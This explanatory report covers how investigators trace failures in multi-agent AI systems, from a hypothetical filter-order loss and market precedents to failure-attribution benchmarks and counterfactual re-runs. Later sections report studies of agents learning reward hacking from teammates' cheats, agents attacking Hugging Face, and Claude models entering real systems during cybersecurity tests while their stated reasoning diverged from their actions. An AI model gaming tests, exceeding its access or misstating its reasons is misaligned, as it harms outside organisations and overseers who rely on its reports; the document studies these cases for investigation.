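CAT handles hundreds of billions of records on a busy day. Its central budget for 2025 was about $250 million, several times the estimate when the SEC approved the plan, and brokers also pay for their own reporting systems. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the central costs between the exchanges and the brokers on each side of a trade. A federal appeals court overturned the approval in July 2025, partly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers.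 The SEC also began a broad review of the system that year, so CAT's funding and scope were both in dispute at the start of 2026.

CAT covers shares and share options but not futures. The sale of 75,000 contracts and Sarao's orders were both in futures, so regulators investigating a repeat of the 2010 crash would still have to join CAT's records to CME's. This boundary follows the division between the SEC and the CFTC, but trading programs can operate in both markets.

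### The Treasury market in 2014

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. No news explained the move. The Treasury, the SEC, the CFTC, the Federal Reserve Board and the New York Fed published a joint report nine months later and found no single cause.

They had detailed records from the futures exchange and from the electronic platforms where dealers trade with one another. They had much less on trades between dealers and their customers, because nobody routinely collected that data. In 2017, brokers began reporting their government bond trades to FINRA.

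The agencies grouped accounts by type of organisation, such as banks and hedge funds, whereas Kirilenko and colleagues had grouped them by how they traded. Grouping by organisation helps an investigator decide whom to question, but grouping by behaviour is more useful when one company runs several programs with different strategies, such as a purchasing agent and a sales agent. An investigator could label each agent both ways.

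### A mistake about units in 2022

The crash of 2 May 2022 came from a mistake very similar to the one in the filter case. A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the one for dollar value, and created a basket worth $444 billion.

The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the $444 billion sell order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. The trader had dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

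The falls were worst in the Nordic countries, so records from the Stockholm exchange would have shown a surge of sell orders, but the explanation for them was in one bank's order system in London. Two British regulators fined the bank's London business a total of £61.6 million in 2024, and Germany's regulator fined its Frankfurt-based European arm about €13 million the same year.

That system recorded what the trader had entered and what the controls had blocked, so the regulators did not have to choose between several theories as they had after 2010. The broker's records could provide the same information in the filter case. An investigator also needs to know what was on the screen. A log entry reading "warning acknowledged" would be accurate, but it would not show that most of the bank's warnings were out of sight.

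### A timeline for the filter order

Someone investigating a failure in an agent network can copy much of what the regulators did. The first step is to describe which events each log records, whose clock it uses, what its names and units mean, and which periods are missing. The investigator can safely translate the entries into common fields only after doing this, and should keep the original text beside each entry.

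The investigator next matches the two sides of every handover, as CAT does, and can then convert times to one clock, giving ranges where the records do not support a single figure. The table uses the broker's clock and the earlier calculation that the hospital's was between 2.8 and 3.3 seconds ahead. The time at which the broker sent the order, 10:00:04.0, is an assumption.

| Time by the broker's clock | Event | Quantity as written | Single filters | Whose records show it |
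|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days earlier | The supplier's message reaches the broker | None | None | Supplier and broker |
| 10:00:01.6 to 10:00:02.1 | The hospital sends its request | 1,200 filters | 1,200 | Hospital and broker |
| 10:00:02.1 to 10:00:04.0 | The broker's agent reads the note | None | None | Broker only |
| 10:00:04.0 | The broker sends the order | 1,200 boxes | 120,000 | Broker and supplier |
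| After 10:00:04.0 | The supplier receives the order | 1,200 boxes | 120,000 | Broker and supplier |
| After 10:00:04.0 | The broker instructs the payment | 1.8 million euros | 120,000, at 15 euros each | Broker and payment service |

The order of the last two events has not been established, but a spreadsheet has to list one above the other. A reader could easily mistake that placement for evidence of which came first, so the investigator should mark such pairs as having no established order.

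Converting the quantities to single filters makes the mistake obvious. If the investigator had instead loaded every log into a database with one "quantity" column, that column would have contained 1,200 for both the request and the order, repeating the broker's mistake and hiding it. The conversion relies on the supplier's statement that a box holds 100 filters, so the table also needs the original wording.

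The final column shows that the timeline is weakest where the agent reads the note, because only the broker recorded that step. A preliminary report could list gaps like this one and the explanations that remain possible, as the regulators did twelve days after the flash crash. The companies could then correct mistakes and preserve the missing records while they still exist.

### What markets have that agent networks lack

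Stock exchanges accept orders only in fixed formats, with separate fields for the security, quantity, price and whether the customer is buying or selling. Once somebody has worked out the differences between two exchanges' formats, a computer can translate records from one to the other. Agents, however, can do business in ordinary sentences. A program could find every message that mentions boxes, but someone would have to read each one to decide whether it described one product, one supplier or a general rule.

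Fixed formats also let some errors through. The Citigroup order was validly formatted because it had a number in a numeric field. An order form for agents could require a unit and the total price as well as the quantity, and reject the order if the total exceeded the customer's limit.

Brokers need a licence, and exchanges know which firm sent each order. A regulator can fine a broker that reports badly or stop it from trading. But anyone can start an agent, and a supplier that refuses to keep records may lose only the customers who ask for records. A marketplace's rules would bind its members but wouldn't apply to agents that met elsewhere.

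Financial supervisors also have legal powers over everyone in their market. The CFTC could order more than 40 traders to explain what they had done on 6 May, and supervisors can ask foreign counterparts for trading records. No authority could put the same questions to all five companies in the filter case.

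## Finding the action that caused the failure

The timeline of the filter order puts six events in sequence, but it does not show which one caused the loss. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and action "failure attribution". Since 2025, most have looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. This works well for simple failures but gives odd answers when several things went wrong at once.

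### Decisive errors

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, treat a run as a series of steps in which one agent acts at a time. They write Z(τ) = 1 if the run τ failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. To test a mistake, an investigator keeps everything before it, replaces it with a correct action and works out how the rest of the run would have gone. If τ′ is the corrected run, the mistake was a decisive error when

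Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest is the root cause.

Suppose that without the note about boxes, the broker's agent would have ordered 1,200 single filters and the supplier would have delivered them. Deleting the note would have prevented the loss. A price check before the payment would also have prevented it, because the hospital expected to pay 18,000 euros, not 1.8 million. The stored note and the missing check are both decisive errors, and the rule selects the note because it came first.

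The supplier's message came before the note. If the message had also said that a box holds 100 filters, the broker's agent might have ordered 12 boxes. But the definition covers only mistakes, and a true statement about how a supplier counts may not be a mistake. The investigator can't use the formula to tell whether it was, and has to decide what a careful supplier would have written.

### Why the earliest error?

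Zhang and colleagues chose the earliest error as a practical way to handle runs with several errors. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *StepFinder*, arguing that early errors cascade and citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. However, one late error is as simple an explanation as one early error. A broker that wanted to prevent the next loss might also do better to add the price check, which would catch wrong quantities unrelated to notes.

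*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which is to find the first failure from which the run never recovers. In one run, Zhang's team had blamed an early step, but the agents got past that problem by switching from a web browser to a file reader. Barke and colleagues blamed a later step, where an agent made up a file location.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes each agent's role into account when assigning blame. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, that agent gets the blame, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under this rule, if the UK payment service had agreed to compare prices, the root cause of the filter loss would be its missed check rather than a note in Singapore. That may be useful to an engineer, but a court would want to know why the broker's mistake no longer counted.

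### When either error would have been enough

Suppose the broker's agent had stored two notes, one from the supplier and one from a catalogue, and either would have made it order boxes. It would still have ordered them if only one note were deleted, so neither is a decisive error. The missing price check is then the only decisive error and replaces the supplier's note as the root cause, even though that note is just as misleading as before. If nobody could have checked the price either, the run would have no decisive error, despite a loss of nearly 1.8 million euros.

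Lawyers have the same difficulty with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Researchers on agents have tried to get around it in two ways, and neither works well here:

- Zhang and colleagues say that the actions after the corrected one are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If this means that later agents stop making mistakes too, correcting the first note also removes the second. But then almost any early mistake would count as decisive, because the imagined run repairs everything that follows it.
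- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the correction that reduces the failure most when no single one would fully prevent it. With two notes, deleting either one reduces the loss by nothing, so the rule can't choose between them.

### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a fuller account in the early 2000s, known as actual causation. It starts with a model of how each fact depends on others. For the version with two notes, let N₁ and N₂ be 1 if the agent has the first and second notes, C be 1 if somebody checks the price, B be 1 if the agent orders boxes, and L be 1 if the hospital loses money. Then:

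- B = 1 if N₁ = 1 or N₂ = 1
- L = 1 if B = 1 and C = 0

What actually happened was N₁ = 1, N₂ = 1 and C = 0, so B = 1 and L = 1. In the version of the definition that Halpern published in 2015, something is a cause of the loss if it meets these conditions:

1. It happened, and so did the loss.
2. Changing it would have prevented the loss, perhaps while holding some other facts as they actually were.
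3. No smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The two notes together are a cause, because removing both gives B = 0 and L = 0. Each note alone is only part of that cause. The missing price check is a cause by itself.

Holding other facts fixed matters when one error prevents another that would have caused the same loss. Suppose there was only one note and no chance of a price check, but the broker's ordering tool added "boxes" to any order without a unit. The agent wrote "boxes" because of the note, so the tool added nothing. Without the note, the agent would have left out the unit and the tool would have added "boxes", causing the same loss. The "but for" test therefore identifies neither the note nor the tool as a cause.

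Halpern's definition lets the investigator hold fixed the fact that the tool added nothing that day. Removing the note then prevents the loss, so the note is a cause. The tool's setting is not a cause, because changing it would not have affected an order that already said "boxes". This matches the ordinary view that the tool was a hazard but did not cause this loss.

Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of responsibility in 2004. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the action becomes decisive. With two notes, an investigator has to remove one before the other becomes decisive, so each note gets one half. The missing check gets 1 because it is decisive without any other change. These numbers measure how close each action came to being decisive, and a court need not divide damages the same way.

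One drawback of the account is that it counts the hospital's request as a cause, since the loss would not have happened without it. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later proposed ranking causes by how far they depart from what is normal, which would rank an ordinary request low. But somebody then has to decide what is normal for an agent.

The account also needs the equations, which nobody has for a language model. The agent might order 1,200 boxes in 70% of runs with the note and in 5% without it. Investigators can estimate these rates by re-running the agent, but the rates do not show what would have happened on that day.

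### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could find decisive errors by reading logs. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. The agents were trying to answer questions that required searching the web or reading files. An algorithm had assembled the agent teams for 126 runs. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and were usually much longer.

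Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels, and the three discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

In the experiments, a model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. At best, the models named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

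Two newer methods, CHIEF and EMFA, convert the log into a graph of which steps depended on which. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) presents CHIEF, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) presents EMFA. Zheng, Wu and colleagues also gave recent commercial models simple prompts in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The first four rows below come from Liao and colleagues, and the last two from Zheng and colleagues.

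| Method | Right agent, hand-built | Right step, hand-built | Right agent, generated | Right step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

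The small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. EMFA's lead over CHIEF in finding the right step on the hand-built system is two runs out of 58. CHIEF's own paper reports 52.0% for steps in the generated systems, higher than EMFA's score. The percentages in the last two rows correspond to only 28 hand-built and 63 generated runs.

The table suggests that better models have helped as much as better methods. EMFA's scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and recent models with a simple prompt do about as well. But these recent models still pick the wrong step about half the time in the generated systems and more often in the hand-built one. Their answers could help an investigator decide which part of a log to read first, but they aren't reliable enough to serve as a finding against a company.

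Small specialised models are another option. StepFinder, from Zhu and colleagues, takes 0.61 seconds for each run from the generated systems, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest language-model method they tested. The model trained in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) finds the right step in 63.3% of runs on a different benchmark. An automated process created that benchmark, partly by planting faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

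### How a graph method works

EMFA looks for the decisive error in five stages. If an investigator gave it the combined logs of the filter order, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Find where the failure became visible.** A language model turns the original request into a list of requirements, here 1,200 filters at 15 euros each. The program then looks near the end of the run for the result that breaks them, which is the payment of 1.8 million euros.
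2. **Link the steps.** The model divides the run into smaller tasks and connects each step to the steps whose information it used. The payment depends on the order, and the order depends on the hospital's request and the note.
3. **Trace the error.** The program follows these links backwards from the payment to collect every step that could have contributed. The model then goes through those steps in time order and marks where an error entered, passed on, changed or disappeared. It also looks separately for loops, in which agents keep repeating an attempt without making progress.
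4. **Choose candidates.** The model picks up to two steps from the links and up to two from the loops. The candidates here would probably be storing the note and placing the order.
5. **Test each candidate.** The model judges whether a minimal repair of each step would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would have worked, it follows fixed rules, such as preferring the step that introduced an error to the steps that passed it on.

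Much of EMFA's accuracy comes from the links. When Liao and colleagues removed the candidates that came from them, EMFA found the right step in only 1.7% of the hand-built system's runs. Removing the loop candidates mattered more for the generated systems, where accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

The last stage relies on the model's prediction of what would have happened, because EMFA does not re-run the agents. Xia, Gao and colleagues note in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) that different re-runs may point to different causes, because changing one step often changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents.

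CHIEF has the model write a test for each part of the task, then searches the parts that failed their tests. This suits long runs because it can skip the parts that passed. It also ignores mistakes that the agents later corrected.

### Checking every step against rules

Microsoft's AgentRx (Barke et al.) looks for broken rules. It generates the rules from the descriptions of the agents' tools, company policy and what has happened so far in the run. Each rule has a condition that determines when it applies. AgentRx checks the rules step by step and records each violation with its evidence. A language model then uses this record to choose the critical step and the type of failure.

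In one example, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that the number must match the tool's reply, counted the options in the reply and found a mismatch. In the filter case, a rule could require each order's price to match the price in the customer's request. The broker's records contain both prices, so the check would flag the order immediately.

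Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports results on 115 failed runs covering retail tasks, cloud-service faults, and web and file tasks. AgentRx was 23.6 percentage points better than simply prompting a model at locating the critical failure, and 22.9 points better at naming its cause. The paper by Barke and colleagues now covers 170 runs and shows that the benefit varies widely. Accuracy in locating the critical failure rose from 29.9% to 42.7% on the retail tasks, but only from 32.6% to 36.4% on Magentic-One.

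A broken rule may be a consequence of the real mistake. In one run, an agent had not downloaded a PDF but planned the rest of its work as if it had. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that stopped the run at step 51, rather than to this mistake. An investigator can at least check such a finding, because the record shows which rule the agent broke and where.

### What fuller traces add

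The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues found that, as a result, developers could not reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. It includes each agent's full input and tool records, descriptions of the systems, and a way to re-run them.

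They then hid parts of the records from the same attribution method to see how much each part mattered.

| What the method could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except descriptions of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Giving the method full records instead of outputs alone raised its accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure by 76% in relative terms, to 30% of runs. Letting it re-run the system raised accuracy only to 33%.

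In the filter case, the broker's outputs would show an order for 1,200 boxes, while the note would appear only in the agent's input. An investigator who saw only the outputs would probably blame the agent for inventing the unit.

### How far experts agree

These scores are all valid only if the experts' labels are correct. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by asking three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 runs, without guidance on what counted as a good strategy. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and just one marked 56.1%.

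The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how to do the task. If one expert thinks an agent should have searched the web first and another thinks it was fine to start by writing code, they will identify different steps as the first mistake.

Other teams report much better agreement. Barke and colleagues measured 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Chen and colleagues measured 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a similar scale, before their experts discussed the cases. But Barke's annotators worked from shared guidelines and a fixed list of failure types. Their high score shows that people can apply the same convention consistently, but the convention may still miss the true cause.

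According to In and colleagues, models do badly on Who&When because it accepts only one answer. They ranked steps by how many experts had marked each one, then compared that ranking with one built from several of a model's answers. For the hand-built system, the best single model scored 0.44 out of 1, against 0.13 for random guesses. Combining models from different companies raised the score to about 0.50. The objection is reasonable, but a ranking earns partial credit, so these scores do not show that models are better at finding the one step that matters most.

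A ranking would suit a dispute like the filter case. The hospital's expert might blame the missing price check, while the broker's expert might blame the supplier's message. A report that lists both, with the reasons for each, would be more useful to a judge than one that names a single cause.

### What models encode but do not report

Zheng and colleagues looked inside seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) to see why the models did so badly. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to pick out the failing step from the numbers inside a model as it processes the log.

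The probes did much better than the models' own answers. On the generated systems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right step in at most 14.3% of runs when prompted, while a probe on the same model found it in 47.6%. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

To try to close the gap, the researchers identified the parts of the model that focused on the failing step and fed their results into the parts that shaped its answer. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 30.2%, which suggests that it had some of the information but did not use it when answering.

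The probes were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so part of their advantage may come from patterns the prompted models had no chance to learn, such as where errors usually occur. The study does not show whether large commercial models have the same gap. Even a very accurate probe would give an investigator only a step number, without a reason that the accused company could challenge.

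### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some failures have no single culprit, even when every log is complete. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how agents learn reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code.

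The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

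Looking for a decisive error in such a network raises the problem of the two notes again. In another experiment, 44% of Luna agents cheated when no teammate had, 96% did so after seeing one accepted cheat, and 100% did so after seeing three. For an agent that saw three cheats, removing one would probably have changed nothing, because a single cheat was nearly always enough.

Even when an agent has seen only one teammate cheat, it is uncertain whether that caused the agent to cheat too. Out of 100 agents that saw one accepted cheat, about 96 would cheat, but about 44 would have cheated without seeing it. If seeing a cheat never makes an agent more honest, about 52 of the 96 cheated because they saw the teammate's cheat, and investigators cannot identify those 52 from the logs.

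The setup also contributed. Of 68 single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not told this. Whoever wrote that statement and the faulty test influenced every agent, but a method that must attribute the failure to an agent and a step cannot attribute it to the statement or the test.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. An operator who chooses a model that copies neighbouring agents could therefore share the blame.

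Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the figures do not show how often cheating spreads in ordinary business. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem. But the same pattern could arise if hundreds of brokers' agents copied an ambiguous note from one another. An investigator could show that the note increased the number of wrong orders without being able to prove that it caused any particular one.

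### From one team's log to five companies' records

In these benchmarks, the agents worked for one team on one task, and a single log recorded who acted when. Several things change when the agents belong to different companies.

"Earliest" may not have a clear meaning when agents can act at the same time. In the benchmarks, only one agent acts at a time, so it is always clear which of two steps came first. In the filter case, the records do not show whether the supplier received the order before the broker sent the payment instruction. If accepting such a large order and paying for it without a check were both mistakes, nobody could say which happened first.

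The companies may also disagree about what counts as a failure, whereas agents working on a benchmark question are all trying to find its right answer. The hospital lost nearly 1.8 million euros, but the supplier made a large sale at its normal price. An investigator therefore has to decide whose success to measure before testing whether a correction would have turned failure into success.

Failures are also harder to trace in long runs. Wang and colleagues' paper on DCFA reports that the earlier methods found the right step in about 15% of runs with 10 steps, but in almost none with close to 100. EMFA is less affected by length, though it names the wrong agent more often in some of the longer runs. The filter case covers nine days, during which the broker's agent may have handled thousands of other messages.

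Missing logs are probably the most serious difficulty. Chen and colleagues hid the inputs but kept every agent's outputs, whereas an investigator may get no logs from one of the companies. If the broker refuses to hand over its records, the remaining logs contain the hospital's request, the supplier's message, the supplier's acceptance of the order and the payment. A method that must pick a step from these logs will usually blame a company that cooperated, and other companies may then decide to withhold their logs.

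AgentRx can return "inconclusive" when it finds no well-supported critical failure. That option is essential when the records come from several companies. The investigator should also treat each gap in the records as a place where the error may have occurred, and name the company that could supply the missing information.

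## Re-running agents and reading their stated reasoning

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened without it. Investigators can test this by running the agent again from a point shortly before the failure, with one thing changed. They can also read the reasoning the model wrote at the time, though it may not explain what the model did.

### What a re-run needs

To re-run the broker's agent, an investigator has to restore everything that could have affected its order on the day.

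| What to restore | Why it matters in the filter case |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | A later version may handle units better |
| The system prompt and tool descriptions | They may tell the agent how to write an order |
| The program around the model | It may have dropped the supplier's name from the note |
| Settings, such as how much chance affects the choice of words | They change how often the agent makes the mistake |
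| The agent's memory just before the order | Later notes could correct the mistake or repeat it |
| The hospital's request, word for word | It may have left out the unit |
| The replies that tools gave on the day | The supplier's catalogue may have changed since |

Some of this is confidential, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators use the system on the company's premises or through a special connection with technical support.

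Recorded tool replies also keep the re-run from doing harm. With live tools, an agent that repeated its mistake would order another 120,000 filters. But the recording covers only the calls the agent made in the original run. If the agent asks something new in the re-run, such as how many filters are in a box, there is no recorded answer. The investigator can stop the re-run and count the question as a separate outcome, or invent a reply. When Anthropic re-ran its own models for an incident assessment in September 2026, it had a Claude model write the missing replies, and warned that these could not perfectly reproduce the original environment.

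In a re-run, an agent may also notice that something is off and conclude that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated the situation as fake in some way. A purchasing agent might take less care over an order it thought was a rehearsal, so investigators should restore small details too, such as the date in the prompt.

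### Why the same input can give different outputs

Part of the variation comes from the random choice of each token. If the model gives "boxes" a probability of 60% and "filters" 40%, two runs can easily differ. The output can still change even if an operator fixes the random numbers with a seed or makes the software always take the most probable token.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

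*LLM-42* (2026) explains how the order of additions depends on other people's requests. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, in groups whose size changes from moment to moment. The chips' software divides up its additions differently for different group sizes, so other customers' requests could slightly change the probabilities behind the broker's order. This affects the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one run has written "boxes" and another "filters", the rest can differ completely.

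*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this in 2025 as a main reason that models give inconsistent answers. Engineers have since written routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, and have produced outputs that match to the last bit. *CoRun* (2026) found that these routines can make matrix multiplication, a basic step in running a model, up to 36.2 times slower, and proposes a faster method based on how the server schedules requests. Consistent arithmetic is not enough by itself. According to *Vosti* (2026), the output can also depend on whether the server kept its earlier work on a text or had to compute it again.

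If the model company had used such a system on the day of the order, an investigator could replay the run exactly. This would show whether the logged input produced the logged order, which is useful if somebody suspects the broker of changing its log, but it would not explain the order. The result of a single replay without the note might depend on the random numbers, so the investigator would still need many runs with different seeds.

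### Models and agents that nobody can run

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could not re-run the main model when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. In July, METR had asked for outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Deactivating the model conflicts with that request, though it is a reasonable precaution after an attack.

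Companies also retire public models, and a broker can't keep a copy of a model it only rents. A newer model is a poor substitute. Anthropic re-ran several models from the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to a harmful plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of the re-runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. If the broker tested only its current model, it might conclude that the note was harmless.

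The broker can't re-run the supplier's agent without the supplier's help. It can treat the supplier's recorded message as a fixed input, which is enough to test how the note affected the order. But it can't find out whether the sales agent would have caught the mistake if the broker's agent had asked, "Do you mean 100 filters in each box?"

### Forty re-runs of the filter order

Suppose the broker cooperates and the original model is still available. The hospital's and the broker's experts agree beforehand how many runs to make, what to change and what counts as a failure, so that neither side can pick the results it likes. Each run starts when the hospital's request arrives and ends when the agent places an order.

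| | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Without the note | 1 | 19 | 5% |

In 20 runs of each kind, the note raised the failure rate by 80 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52 to 91 points for the true difference. With 200 runs of each kind and the same failure rates, the interval would shrink to about 73 to 85 points.

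A court would be more interested in another number. Given that the agent had the note and failed, how likely is it that it would have succeeded without the note? Judea Pearl calls this the probability of necessity, and here the estimate is

(0.85 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.94.

The calculation works like the one for agents that copied a teammate's cheat. Of 100 runs with the note, 85 fail. About 5 of those would have failed without it, so the note was necessary for about 80 of the 85 failures.

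This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The re-runs match the original in everything that affects the order, including the model version and the other notes.
- Only the note differs between the two sets of runs. Deleting it also makes the input shorter, so the experts should also try replacing it with an irrelevant note of the same length.
- The note never prevents a failure. If it sometimes does, fewer than 5 of the 85 failures would have happened anyway, and 0.94 is a minimum.

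The estimate is also less precise than it looks because it relies on a single failure without the note. Three failures would have given 0.82. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.99.

Even if 0.94 were exact, it would describe failures of this kind in general. More re-runs would not show whether the run that cost the hospital nearly 1.8 million euros was one of the 80 or one of the 5. A judge who only has to decide what is more likely than not may still find 0.94 persuasive.

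The figure is also not a share of the blame. The experts might keep the note, add the word "single" to the hospital's request, and find that all 20 runs succeed. The estimate for the missing word would then be 1.0, and the two estimates would add up to more than 1 because most of the failures required both the note and the vague request. The experts could also test whether the broker's software was at fault by keeping the note and restoring the supplier's name.

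### How Anthropic investigated its test incidents

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

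The review relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, along with a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

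In July, Anthropic had also concluded that the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise, because their written reasoning often described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements. By then it had re-run the models from chosen points in the first three incidents, with edited evidence.

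| Model | What it wrote at the time | What the re-runs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Signs that it was real changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did |
| An internal research model | The internet was simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs from that point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Signs that access was forbidden made it act against the company much less often |

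The results for Mythos 5 show most clearly why stated reasoning shouldn't be taken at face value. At one point, with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of re-runs, up from 11%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of re-runs with or without the stronger evidence. If its stated belief had been driving its actions, those should have changed too. The belief may still have played some part, because the model abandoned its original route in every re-run where a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

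The stated reasons of Opus 4.7 were more consistent with its behavior in re-runs. It had written that the company was part of the exercise, and it acted against the company in about 69% of re-runs. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%. Adding a business record showing that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect from a model that already treated the company as real.

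A single run can be misleading, as it was with the internal research model. In July, Anthropic had described the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. The log correctly recorded that the model stopped, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten further actions from the same point, the model usually carried on. When Anthropic inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time, so the content of this model's reasoning did affect what it did next.

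Anthropic also paused the transcripts and asked the models questions. The answers depended heavily on how it asked. In 75% of cases, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to enter the system, but when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it was not authorised. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note.

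The records showed what the models did and wrote, but whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed what it wrote remained a matter of judgement. Tools for examining the model's internal activity picked up hints of doubts it had not written down, but Anthropic treats this evidence as weak. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. They relied on AI graders to classify many of the outputs and could not check every result. Because Anthropic was judging its own products, METR's separate investigation of the same incidents will be an important check.

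### Whether stated reasoning is the real reason

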